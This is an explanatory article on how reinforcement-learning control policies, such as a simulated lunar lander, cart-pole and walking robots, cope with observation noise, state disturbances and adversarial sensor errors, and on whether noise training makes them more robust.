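# Robustness of reinforcement-learning policies to observation noise and state disturbances, and data augmentation at execution time

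## What does a trained policy see, and what can disturb it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent takes an action, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. Over many attempts, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent to collect more reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the part that learns is a neural network. Training produces a policy, which is a function from what the agent observes to an action. Researchers have trained policies to play video games, fly simulated drones and steer robot arms.

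Such a policy is robust if it keeps working when conditions differ from those in training, as they nearly always do. A policy trained in a clean simulator may later get its readings from a cheap sensor, act through a worn motor, or face a table that stands ten centimetres further away. All of these lower the reward, so the reward alone doesn't show which one is responsible. The sensor affects the policy's observations, the motor affects how its actions are carried out, and the table's position changes the environment, so a remedy for one problem may not help with another.

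### A lander as an example

In *Lunar Lander*, a test task from the Farama Foundation's widely used Gymnasium library, a simulated spacecraft has to land on a pad at coordinates (0, 0). The state is the true condition of the simulated world, such as the craft's actual position, speed and tilt. The observation is what the policy receives, which here is eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, angle, rate of turn, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. At every time step, the policy either does nothing or fires the left, main or right engine.

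The lander's observation covers almost the whole state, but observations often cover much less. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained agents on 1980s video games, giving them the screen image but not the game machine's internal memory. A single frame does not show which way a ball is travelling, so the network took the last four frames as input.

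The lander's reward rises as the craft approaches the pad, slows down and levels out. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3, and the final step adds 100 if the craft comes to rest or subtracts 100 if it crashes. An episode, one attempt from start to finish, counts as solved at 200 points and lasts at most 1,000 steps.

The sum of rewards is the return. Learning algorithms usually work with a discounted version,

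$$R_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that lie further off. With γ = 0.99, a landing bonus of 100 points that is 300 steps away counts for about 5 points now; with γ = 0.999 it counts for 74. The 200-point threshold, by contrast, refers to the plain undiscounted total.

The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

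Two learning algorithms recur throughout the experiments. In DQN (deep Q-network), developed by Mnih and colleagues, a network estimates a Q-value for each available action, and the policy takes the action with the highest value. Mnih and colleagues used the same design and training procedure for every game, although *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on the field, notes that a network trained on one game could not play another well.

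Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. As described in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), it runs the current policy for a while, then raises the probability of actions that turned out better than expected and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule keeps each update small. Once an action's probability has moved by a set fraction in the favoured direction (20% in the paper's best-scoring setting), moving it further does not improve the training objective.

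DQN needs a short list of actions to choose from, which suits the lander and video games. PPO also handles continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, so it is used more often in research on walking robots.

### One time step, and where it can go wrong

Sensors turn the true state of the world into an observation, the policy turns the observation into an action, and engines or motors carry the action out. The physics then produces the next state and a reward, and the loop repeats. This is formally called a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and action.

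*Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks built around this loop. It adds "disruptors" that alter what the policy receives from the world, the actions it sends back, and the world itself. A somewhat finer division is useful here.

| Perturbation | Where it enters | Example on the lander | What the policy receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation noise | Between the world and the policy | The height reading is 0.05 too high | A wrong reading of an unchanged state |
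| State disturbance | The true state | A gust pushes the craft sideways | A correct reading of the new position |
| Action noise | Between the policy and the engines | The main engine fires too weakly | A correct reading of the result, one step later |
| Dynamics change | The rule that produces the next state | Gravity is half as strong | Correct readings, while familiar actions have unfamiliar effects |
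| Changed appearance | The scene in front of a camera | A camera-guided lander flies over ground of another colour | An accurate image unlike those in training |

The benchmark can also corrupt the reward the agent receives. This matters during learning, but an ordinary trained policy does not use the reward.

Observation noise and state disturbances are the easiest pair to confuse. Control Engineering's *Noise and disturbances in process control* compares a disturbance to a crosswind pushing a truck sideways, and noise to snow obscuring the driver's view. Suppose the lander is directly above the pad, at x = 0, and a gust moves it to x = 0.1. The sensor reads 0.1, the policy steers left, and the craft returns. Now suppose the craft is still at x = 0 but the sensor reads 0.1 by mistake. The policy receives the same input, so it steers left again, and this time it pushes the craft off course.

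The severity depends on whether the error changes between steps. If each step brings a new error that is as often positive as negative, later readings show most of the drift and the policy steers back, using some extra fuel and tilting the craft. A constant error is worse in one respect, because later position readings don't reveal it. If a sensor always reads 0.1 too high, the policy steers until the reading is zero, which puts the craft at x = −0.1. Robust Gymnasium's documentation page *Observation Disruptor* offers both kinds of error, as random draws and as a fixed shift. Its code advances the simulated body with the chosen action before altering the observation, so the noise does not directly alter the simulated state. The code adds the same random draw to every entry of the observation, so all readings shift together, whereas independent sensors would have separate errors.

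How a perturbation changes over time matters for pushes too. In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022) studied a cart-pole, a cart that must move to keep a hinged pole upright. They disturbed the readings (in metres, radians and their rates), the action (as a force in newtons on the cart) and the physics (as a tapping force on the top of the pole). They applied each disturbance in five shapes: white noise (a fresh random value at every time step), a step that starts and stays, a brief impulse, and two repeating waves. White noise tends to cancel out over time, but a step persists, so the policy has to settle into a new balance.

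Terminology in this literature is inconsistent, so a method's name is a poor guide to what it protects against. Glossop and colleagues use "observation/state disturbances" for sensor errors that leave the true state unchanged. Gu and colleagues call both wind and a relocated table external disturbances. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) notes that some authors use "robust reinforcement learning" to mean robustness to an altered environment, which is a different problem from robustness to wrong observations.

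### Random errors, worst-case errors and the budget

A random perturbation is drawn from a fixed distribution, regardless of what the policy does. A worst-case, or adversarial, perturbation is the allowed perturbation that lowers the return the most. The worst case matters even when nobody is attacking the system. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, give the example of a car that plans its route from a satellite position. An error of a few metres that is harmless on an open road can send the car into a wall at a corner, so anyone who has to guarantee safety must consider the worst case.

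"Among all those allowed" carries a lot of weight. An adversary that could replace the observation with anything would make the problem trivial, so Zhang and colleagues restrict it to a set of states near the true one. This is part of their state-adversarial Markov decision process, a version of the loop in which an adversary alters the observation and leaves the state alone. The usual way to define the set is a budget ε (epsilon), the largest change allowed. (PPO's clipping fraction also goes by the letter ε and has nothing to do with it.)

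If ε = 0.05 applies separately to each of the lander's six continuous readings, leaving out the two leg flags, a true horizontal position of 0.30 may appear as anything from 0.25 to 0.35. Because the simulator scales its readings differently, 0.05 corresponds to half a length unit horizontally, a third of a unit vertically, and about 3 degrees of tilt. Dai (2025), in *The Implementation of Test Time Augmentation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, accounts for this by setting the limit as a share of the range each reading covered in training. If horizontal position ran from −1 to 1, a share of 4% would allow an error of 0.08 either way.

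A budget also needs a norm, the rule for measuring the size of a change across several numbers at once. The example above uses the maximum norm, which allows every reading to be off by 0.05 at the same time. Under the Euclidean norm, 0.05 limits the ordinary length of the combined error across all six readings, so an even split allows about 0.02 for each. Tests in two papers may therefore differ considerably in severity even if both report ε = 0.05.

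Random noise within a budget rarely comes close to the worst case. Suppose the most harmful error on the lander puts each of the six readings at a particular end of its allowed interval. A uniform random draw has a 1 in 20 chance of landing within a tenth of ε of that end for any one reading, and a 1 in 64 million chance for all six at once. An adversary picks that error at every step. A good average score under random noise is therefore weak evidence about the worst case. But a sensor with ordinary random error will not behave like an adversary, and a designer who plans for an adversary may give up performance without any benefit.

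Gaussian noise has no hard limit. A reading whose noise has a standard deviation of 0.05 is off by more than 0.05 about a third of the time, so a standard deviation and a budget of the same size are not comparable. The exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, so experiments report the damage done by the attacks researchers tried (Gu and colleagues had a large language model choose the false readings), and a stronger attack may exist.

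### Three tests that go by the name of robustness

Korkmaz (2024), in *A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposes classifying work on generalisation by which part of the Markov decision process changes, and separating training methods from testing methods. Applied to tests of a trained policy, this scheme distinguishes three things that papers often treat as one.

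**The same environment with noise.** The environment is the same as in training, but the policy's observations are noisy. The right action depends on the true state, which the noise does not change, so an ideal policy would act as it does on clean observations. The natural baseline is clean performance, the same policy's score without disturbances.

When a task has a new appearance or layout, the policy's observation is accurate but unfamiliar. The two changes need separate treatment because moving a door handle changes the correct action, while repainting a wall does not. In one robot-arm task from Gu and colleagues, the distance of a door and the height of its handle vary together. In another, an object's position and colour vary together, so a policy may learn to use colour as a clue to position. The standard lander's policy receives eight numbers and no image, so success on that task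 cannot show robustness to changes in appearance or how well a policy would work with a camera.

**Changed dynamics.** Gravity on the lander is −10 by default and can be set anywhere between 0 and −12, but none of the eight readings includes it. At −5 the policy may receive the same correct readings as in training, even though the best use of the engines is different. A network that takes in only the current observation cannot tell from it which gravity applies. The policy can still respond indirectly, because weaker gravity makes the craft fall more slowly and the policy reacts to vertical velocity. Changes to a robot's body also count as changed dynamics, such as a walking robot's torso growing from 0.3 to 0.5 in the simulator's units.

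Some disturbances are hard to distinguish from changes in dynamics. The lander's optional wind, for example, combines two slow waves that repeat about every 200 and 314 steps. It can therefore blow in one direction for much of a descent, which is closer to a lasting change in dynamics than to a brief push.

In all three tests, it matters when the perturbation is introduced. Gu and colleagues distinguish in-training evaluation, where the perturbation is present in both training and testing, from post-training evaluation, where it appears only in testing. Coping with noise that was present in training is weaker evidence of robustness than coping with noise that first appears in testing.

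Augmentation, the deliberate alteration of observations as a defence, can likewise happen during training or at execution. Training-time augmentation alters the observations while the policy is learning. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) tests this by cropping and recolouring images and by rescaling numerical readings or adding noise to them. Execution-time augmentation, also known as test-time augmentation, leaves the trained network unchanged, runs it on several altered copies of the current observation and combines the resulting actions. Dai does this on the lander, combining the actions by majority vote.

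## How much do perturbations cost a trained policy, and why?

A policy with no special protection may lose almost none or almost all of its return to a perturbation, depending on where the perturbation enters, how long it lasts, and whether its direction is random or chosen to do harm.

### Losses on a cart-pole

Glossop and colleagues compared four learning algorithms on the cart-pole. Two are ordinary algorithms, PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards the policy for varied actions as well as for doing the task. The other two are designed for robustness. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the policy alongside an opponent that learns to push the system off balance, and a variant called RAP draws the opponent from a population. After training, they injected disturbances of increasing strength and ran each policy for 25 episodes of up to 250 time steps. Each time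 step scores 1 if the pole is upright and the cart is centred, and the score falls towards 0 as the system moves away from that state.

| Disturbance | On the physics (taps on the pole) | On the action | On the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| White noise | Score falls steadily as the noise grows | Little loss | Little loss |
| Step that stays | Large loss even from weak steps | PPO nearly perfect up to 5 newtons, then a steep fall | Steep fall once the policy loses its balance |
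| Impulse lasting two time steps | Sharp loss | Sharp loss | Almost no loss, even from very large impulses |
| Sawtooth wave | Large loss | Loss varies by algorithm, smallest for PPO | Score soon drops to zero |
| Triangle wave | Large loss | Slightly larger loss than for the sawtooth | Score drops to zero even sooner |

Glossop and colleagues conclude that policies withstand disturbed actions better than disturbed observations or physics. That holds for the two repeating wave disturbances, but not for impulses, where disturbed observations did almost no damage and disturbed actions did a lot. The ranking also lacks a common scale, because the disturbances are in different units and the experimenters chose each range to run from levels most policies could handle to levels at which all of them failed.

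Glossop and colleagues also measured the root-mean-square error, the typical distance from the goal state. For PPO it was 0.215 without disturbances and 0.264 with strong random noise on the action (a standard deviation of 3). Random taps on the pole of at most 1 newton raised it to 20.1, more than ninety times the error without disturbances. Increasing the pole's length and the masses of the pole and cart by half each raised it to 17.6, although the policy still received correct readings. Pole length mattered more than pole mass, and changing both together hurt less than changing one alone.

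The algorithms designed for robustness had no consistent advantage. RAP's error under the same taps was between 16.4 and 19.8, depending on how strong its training opponents were. RARL with a fairly strong opponent reduced the error to 8.1, but its error without any disturbance was 2.98, about fourteen times PPO's. On a second task, flying a simulated quadrotor in a circle, RAP did better than PPO under action noise and RARL did better under external forces. Each had trained against the kind of disturbance it handled better.

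### Larger robots and chosen errors

Gu and colleagues found similar weaknesses in policies controlling more complicated bodies. They added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or actions of HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The returns of PPO and SAC fell quickly as the noise grew, and fell further when the noise appeared only in testing. Gu and colleagues also tested OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, on a four-legged robot under varying gravity and wind and on a one-legged hopper whose torso and foot changed length. OMPO lost much of its performance on both, even though it had trained with these changes.

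When a language model chose false readings for a PPO policy controlling the four-legged robot, attacking every 100 steps did more damage than attacking every 500. The language model's errors also did more damage than random errors drawn from the same range, 0.2 to 0.8. Random draws average 0.5, so even the random errors resemble those of a sensor that always reads too high.

*Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* compares random and chosen errors more cleanly, by applying both to the same PPO policies within the same budget ε, measured by the maximum norm. The random errors were drawn uniformly. The chosen errors came from a second network that learned by trial and error which false readings lowered the policy's return the most. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes.

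| Simulated robot | ε | No perturbation | Random errors | Learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 636 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 1,086 |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | −872 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | −660 |

Random errors reduced the Ant policy's return by 7%, but when the adversary chose errors within the same size limit, the robot moved backwards. Ant has 111 readings and the lander has eight, so random errors are even less likely to come near the worst case for Ant. This probably explains much of the gap between random and adversarial errors. The hopper has only 11 readings, and random errors reduced its return by a third.

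Researchers have known about errors chosen by an attacker since 2017, when *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues) used the fast gradient sign method to attack policies that played Atari games. For each pixel, this method computes whether raising or lowering the value would push the network away from its preferred action, then shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction it found. *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) describes two refinements from 2017. Kos and Song showed that an attacker can alter only the frames where the policy expects a high return. Lin and colleagues attacked only when the best available action was much better than the worst.

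### Acting on one state while the world is in another

The state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP) of Zhang and colleagues describes all these attacks on observations. If the true state is s, the adversary h shows the policy h(s), which must lie within ε of s:

$$\tilde{s}_t = h(s_t), \qquad \lVert h(s_t) - s_t \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \tilde{s}_t), \qquad s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$$

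Here π is the policy, which gives a probability for each action, and P is the rule that produces the next state. The policy chooses an action based on the false state, but the next state depends on the true one, as when a false position reading made the lander steer off course.

For a fixed policy, finding the most harmful adversary is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. The policy and the physics form the adversary's environment. The adversary's action is the observation it shows the policy, and its reward is the policy's reward with the sign reversed. An attacker can therefore train an adversary with an algorithm such as PPO without looking inside the policy's network. The learned adversary in the table above was trained this way. In a small problem this procedure finds the exact worst case, but a trained neural adversary only approximates it, so the worst-case losses may be larger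 than those in the table.

Finding the best policy is harder when an adversary alters the observations. Without an adversary, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any randomised one. Zhang and colleagues give a three-state example in which this fails once an adversary is present. The best policy without an adversary takes action 2 in state 1 and action 1 in states 2 and 3. The adversary reports state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 otherwise, so this policy takes the wrong action in every state and earns no reward. A policy that picks actions at random still earns some reward, because it ignores its observations and the adversary cannot affect it. In some problems, no policy based only on the current observation is best in every state, because doing better in one state means doing worse in another.

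### A fragile policy without a neural network

Perturbations can lower a policy's reward even when the policy is not a neural network, so the well-known sensitivity of networks to small input changes can't be the whole explanation. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* shows this with an agent that moves between the cells of a small grid. Reaching the target gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, and each visit to a trap gives a reward of −1. The policy is a table with one entry for each cell, computed exactly, so it has no approximation error. With correct observations, the agent walks to the target and earns 1.

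The adversary may report any of the four neighbouring cells in place of the true one. Suppose the agent stands just to the left of a trap, where the table's entry is "up". If the entry for a neighbouring cell is "right", which is the right action there, the adversary reports that cell and the agent steps into the trap. The adversary can then report other neighbours to bring the agent back repeatedly. In the experiment, the agent visited a trap repeatedly and never reached the target, and the paper gives its reward as minus infinity. That must be the undiscounted total, because with the paper's discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to only −10.

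The policy is vulnerable because of the route it plans. The shortest safe route may pass right beside a trap, which is harmless if the agent always observes its position correctly. A smoother network would not fix this, because neighbouring cells sometimes require different actions.

Memory can help when observations may be false, because the current observation no longer identifies the state, and earlier observations and actions carry extra information. In an ordinary Markov decision process, past observations add nothing because the current state contains everything relevant to the future. An agent that knows its starting cell and has moved right twice has good reason to doubt an observation that places it somewhere those moves could not have taken it. On the lander, a sudden jump in the position reading is similarly suspicious if it does not match the velocity reading.

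A fixed adversary turns the problem into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which observations give incomplete or unreliable evidence about the state. The best policy for a POMDP generally depends on the history. For the gridworld, a standard solver found a controller with eight memory states that earned a nearly perfect reward against the adversary that had defeated the table. However, the solver had a model of that adversary, and a new adversary trained against the eight-state controller might reduce its reward more.

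Adding memory to a network does not make it robust either. The same paper trained PPO policies with a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information from one step to the next. Under the strongest of six attacks, Hopper's return was 784 with the LSTM and 636 without it, while HalfCheetah's was −886 with it and −660 without it. Training on clean observations does little to teach a policy to use its memory to check observations for errors.

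### A bound on the loss

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, relate the loss of return to how much false observations change the policy's choice of action. Write J(π) for the expected discounted return on clean observations and J(π^wc) for the return of the same policy under the most harmful adversary. Then

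$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^{wc}) \;\le\; \frac{2\max|R|}{(1-\gamma)^2}\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{wc})[s]\big]$$

max|R| is the largest absolute reward possible in one step. The expectation on the right is an average over the states that the policy visits on clean observations, with later visits counting for less. D_TV is the total variation distance between the clean and perturbed action probabilities, which for a finite set of actions is half the sum of their absolute differences. If the lander's policy would fire the main engine with probability 0.70 on the true reading and 0.69 on the false one, and the probability of firing the left engine rises by 0.01 to make up the difference, the distance is 0.01.

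The factor 1/(1 − γ) appears once because a changed action can affect all later rewards, whose discounted sum is at most max|R|/(1 − γ). It appears again because the adversary can change the action at every step, which multiplies the possible damage by another 1/(1 − γ).

Zhang and colleagues published a version of this bound in 2020 with the constant 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] max|R|, which Andam and colleagues corrected. With γ = 0.99, the correction raises the multiplier of max|R| only from 19,802 to 20,000. Their 2026 version also replaces the largest distance in any state with the average distance over visited states, which gives a better guarantee for a policy that is erratic only in states it never visits.

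With γ = 0.99, rewards of at most 1 in size and an average distance of 0.01, the right-hand side is 20,000 × 0.01 = 200. Discounted returns cannot exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in size, so two returns can never differ by more than 200, and the bound is uninformative. If rewards are never negative, the largest possible loss is only 100. To guarantee a loss of at most 2, the average distance would have to be 0.0001 or less.

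The bound is loose partly because it treats every change of action as equally harmful. A DQN policy always takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the distance in a given state is 0 if the adversary cannot change that action and 1 if it can. Firing one engine instead of another that would work almost as well counts as much as shutting off the main engine just before touchdown.

The bound is still a useful guide to what training should reduce, which is how far the action probabilities can move when the observation moves by ε. Several of the training methods in a later section penalise exactly that. However, the bound limits only the performance lost to perturbations. In the three-state example, the policy that acts at random has a distance of zero and loses nothing to any adversary, but it performs poorly even on clean observations.

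### How one small error grows

An observation error becomes a state disturbance one step later, because the false reading leads to a wrong action that puts the system in a slightly different true state. The damage then depends on whether the policy and the physics together bring the system back on course. If they do, the error fades, but otherwise later steps enlarge it.

In a simple model, each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor k and adds a new error of size w. If the errors always have the same sign, the deviation levels off at 10w when k = 0.9. When k = 1 it grows by w each step, reaching 250w after 250 steps, and when k = 1.1 it passes 1,000w within 50 steps. If the errors have random signs and k = 0.9, the typical deviation is about 2.3w, because many of the errors cancel. This fits the cart-pole results, where policies coped with white noise on their readings and with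 brief impulses but failed under persistent errors.

The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures this growth for one very small disturbance. Two copies of a system that start a distance δ₀ apart are, after t steps, about

$$\delta_t \approx \delta_0\, e^{\lambda t}$$

apart, for as long as the gap stays small. If λ is negative, the copies converge. A positive λ means that they separate exponentially. When they also stay within a limited region, as two walking robots do when they fall out of step with each other, the system is chaotic.

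Young and Pugeault estimated this exponent for policies trained with SAC, the related algorithm TD3, and Dreamer V3, which learns a model of its environment and practises inside it. They trained each algorithm three times on each of seven simulated tasks, then followed disturbances of 0.0001 from 20 starting states for 1,000 steps. The simulators had no randomness, so any later difference came from the disturbance. On the three simple tasks (steering a point mass, balancing a pole and swinging one up), the disturbances died out under SAC and TD3 but grew slowly under Dreamer V3. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, they grew under every algorithm.

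For Dreamer V3 on the walking task, λ was about 0.16 per step, so the gap grew by about 17% each step. At that rate, a disturbance of 0.0001 would reach size 1 after roughly 57 steps. Young and Pugeault observed a similar timescale in a walker controlled by SAC. After they changed the initial angle of its torso by 0.0005 degrees, its movements differed clearly from about step 50, and its total reward varied considerably.

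*On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems* (2026) defines the Lyapunov time as 1/λ and describes it as the horizon beyond which state predictions become effectively meaningless. For this walker, it is about six steps. Making the sensor ten times more precise would delay the loss of predictability by only 14 steps, on top of the 57.

A policy can move unpredictably and still perform well. Dreamer V3 scored 949 out of a possible 1,000 on the walking task despite its positive exponent. On the pole tasks, its states diverged but its rewards did not, because the pole kept circling in a high-reward region. On the walking and running tasks, the rewards diverged too. When Young and Pugeault varied the size of one initial disturbance to a SAC walker, some runs scored far lower than others, although the policy did well on average. Average return does not show this variation,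 which matters most to anyone who needs a limit on the worst run.

Young and Pugeault attribute the instability to the policies, because λ was 0 when the same robots took no actions. That comparison is lenient because a walker that does nothing presumably collapses and lies still. Walking may be hard to stabilise under any controller. However, there is some evidence that a different policy can be more stable on the same body. *GIFT* (2026) followed a simulated humanoid after a single disturbance of 0.0001. The humanoid's possible paths separated under an ordinary SAC policy but stayed close together after further training aimed at stability.

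It is less clear whether a lower exponent λ protects against noisy sensors. Young and Pugeault added a term to Dreamer V3's training that penalises diverging predictions, then tested the policies with Gaussian noise on every observation. Returns under noise improved on four of six tasks, but the improvement did not track the change in λ. The standing task had the largest fall in λ, from 0.169 to 0.065, yet its return under noise barely changed. On the pole swing-up task, the return improved even though λ rose from 0.015 to 0.024. The penalty may have helped in some other way, for example by making the policy's actions less abrupt.

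Policies can also recover from larger pushes on real hardware. In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a learned controller kept a physical pendulum balanced and quickly recovered from taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. The controller had trained on a detailed model of the laboratory's pendulum, and one trained on a simpler model did not transfer successfully. Balancing a pendulum resembles the simple tasks in Young and Pugeault's study, in which a good policy holds the system at one point and returns it there after small errors.

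### How much sensor error can a policy tolerate?

All these experiments fix a perturbation and measure the loss. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) instead fixes the largest acceptable loss and computes how wrong the sensor can be before a given policy exceeds it.

Their method needs an observation model, a table that gives the probability of each possible observation in each state. For a medical test, one entry might be a false-negative rate of 20%. The tolerance δ limits how far any probability in the table may move, so with δ = 0.1 that rate could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. In contrast, ε limits the size of a false reading, regardless of how often it occurs.

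Allowing larger changes to the table can never improve the worst case, so the algorithm can search for δ by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It first tries δ = 0.5 and computes the policy's value under the most harmful table within that distance. If the loss is too large, it tries 0.25 next; otherwise, it tries 0.75, and so on. About 24 halvings locate the answer to within one ten-millionth.

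Kraske and colleagues solve two versions of the problem. In the "sticky" version, the sensor has one fixed set of wrong probabilities, as a badly calibrated instrument would. In the "non-sticky" version, the probabilities may depend on everything that has happened so far. The non-sticky version can be solved in polynomial time, even though the number of possible histories grows exponentially, whereas the sticky one can take exponential time. This is because the policies are finite-state controllers, like the eight-state controller for the gridworld, which retain only their current memory state. Kraske and colleagues prove that the worst non-sticky sensor's probabilities need to depend only on that memory state, the true state and the action. The largest non-sticky example had 16,385 states and took about half an hour.

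The amount of observation error a policy can tolerate varies widely between problems. In the Tiger problem, an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors before opening one. If the policy may lose at most 25% of its value, no probability in its observation model may be off by more than 0.015. In RockSample, where a rover inspects rocks from a distance and collects the good ones, the same limit on lost value allows errors of up to 0.71. Even a completely unreliable sensor would reduce the RockSample policy's value by only 35%, because much of that value doesn't depend on inspecting the rocks correctly.

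Two policies that perform equally well on their intended sensors can also differ in how much measurement error they tolerate. In one of the case studies, a machine inspects manufactured parts. One policy was designed for measurements that are 99% accurate and another for about 90%, and each lets through roughly one in a hundred faulty parts on its intended equipment. As the measurements get worse, the policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerates much more inaccuracy before it exceeds a given error rate, a difference that a test on clean observations would not have revealed.

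The guarantee requires a complete model of the problem, with finite sets of states, actions and observations. It also assumes that observations with zero probability in the original model remain impossible, so it does not cover a broken sensor that starts producing such readings. A neural network that steers a robot from continuous readings has neither a finite model of this kind nor a short list of memory states, so an engineer would have to approximate both before applying the guarantee.

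## Does training with random noise and disturbances harden a policy?

The inspection policy designed for a less accurate machine performed better when measurements got worse. Noise training is meant to have the same effect without a model of the sensor. Developers add random errors to the simulator, and the learning algorithm searches for a policy that still collects reward. This often helps against the kind of noise used in training, and mild noise does little harm. Noise training protects less reliably against other errors, and on hard tasks it can prevent a policy from learning.

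### How noise training works

For a policy that reads positions and velocities, one training step goes as follows:

1. The simulator computes the true state.
2. The training program draws a random error and adds it to the readings.
3. The policy chooses an action from the altered readings.
4. The simulator applies the action to the true state. To train against state disturbances, it also gives the system a random push.
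5. The system earns a reward for what really happened, and after enough steps the learning algorithm updates the policy.

The developer has to choose a noise scale for each reading. A single scale for all readings can be a poor choice because the same number can be a large error in one reading and a small one in another, as on the lander. *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Gaussian noise with a scale of 0.2 radians per second for a drone's rate of turn and 0.5 metres per second squared for its acceleration. It also uses random forces of up to a tenth of the drone's weight.

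The error can change at every step or stay the same for a whole episode. *HiLo* (2025), which trains a humanoid robot, does both. It redraws a random motor force 1,000 times a second and adds an offset, drawn once per episode, to imitate a misaligned joint or an extra load. Between these extremes, *Robust Humanoid Walking on Compliant and Uneven Terrain with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) redraws joint friction and body masses about every half second, and reports that this worked much better than drawing them once per episode.

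Noise doesn't have to be added to every part of the learning algorithm. PPO and SAC also train a critic, a second network that predicts returns. The finished policy runs without the critic, so the fall-recovery drone's critic received the true state while the policy received noisy readings.

### Why it can work

The best response to a reading depends on how reliable the reading is. Suppose the lander's true horizontal position follows a normal distribution around the pad with standard deviation s, and the sensor adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of the true position from a single reading y is then

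$$\hat{x} = \frac{s^2}{s^2+\sigma^2}\,y$$

With s = 0.1 and no noise, the factor is 1. With σ = 0.1 it is 0.5, so a policy trained at that noise level should steer as if the craft were only half as far from the pad as the sensor shows. With a perfect sensor, this policy corrects its course too slowly, so training with noise makes it perform worse when there is none. If the noise doubles to σ = 0.2, the factor should be 0.2, so the policy overreacts, though less than one trained without noise.

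Handling noise well does not guarantee a safety margin against other errors. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this on a problem that the control theorist John Doyle published in 1978:

$$x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + B_w w_t, \qquad y_t = Cx_t + v_t$$

The state x consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, u is the action, and the reading y covers only x₁. The term w is a random disturbance, and v is sensor noise. Without control, deviations grow by roughly 10% per step. The policy has to minimise the average of 1,000(x₁ + x₂)² + u².

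Engineers can calculate the best policy for such a problem exactly. This policy keeps a running estimate of the state from past readings and acts in proportion to that estimate. Its average cost is about 137,300, the lowest possible on the nominal system, the one the equations describe. But it keeps the system stable only if the real action is between 0.9802 and 1.0007 times the intended strength, so a motor that pushes 0.1% too hard would make the system unstable.

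Venkataraman and Seiler then searched for a policy, as reinforcement learning does. They started from 30,000 random policies, improved each in 100 small steps and kept the best. Its cost was about 8% above the optimum, and its safe range was still very narrow, from 0.9633 to 1.0109. The reward measured performance only on the nominal system, so it did not favour a wider range.

To widen the range, they multiplied the action by a random factor between 1 − b and 1 + b during training. A policy that becomes unstable at some of these strengths has an enormous cost there, so minimising the average cost now favours policies that stay stable at all of them. Raising b from 0 to 0.4 increased both the safety margin and the cost. A simplified model of a flexible aircraft showed the same trade-off.

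Stronger random disturbances w instead made the margin smaller. Venkataraman and Seiler point out that w enters from outside the control loop, whereas a wrong motor strength acts inside it and multiplies the policy's actions. A developer who worries about motor strength therefore has to vary it in training, not just increase the disturbances.

### The price in clean performance

*Search for Robust Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2020) trained cart-pole policies at each of four noise levels and tested them at all four. Each policy pushed left or right depending on the sign of a weighted sum of the four readings. At noise level 1, the Gaussian noise on each reading was as large as that reading's spread under a random policy. The table shows rewards for policies that a genetic algorithm found, relative to the reward from training and testing without noise.

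| Test noise | Trained at 0 | Trained at 0.25 | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

Training with noise did not lower scores on clean readings here, but any harm would have been hard to detect on this task. An episode lasts at most 200 steps and earns one point per step, so a policy can balance the pole less precisely without losing points.

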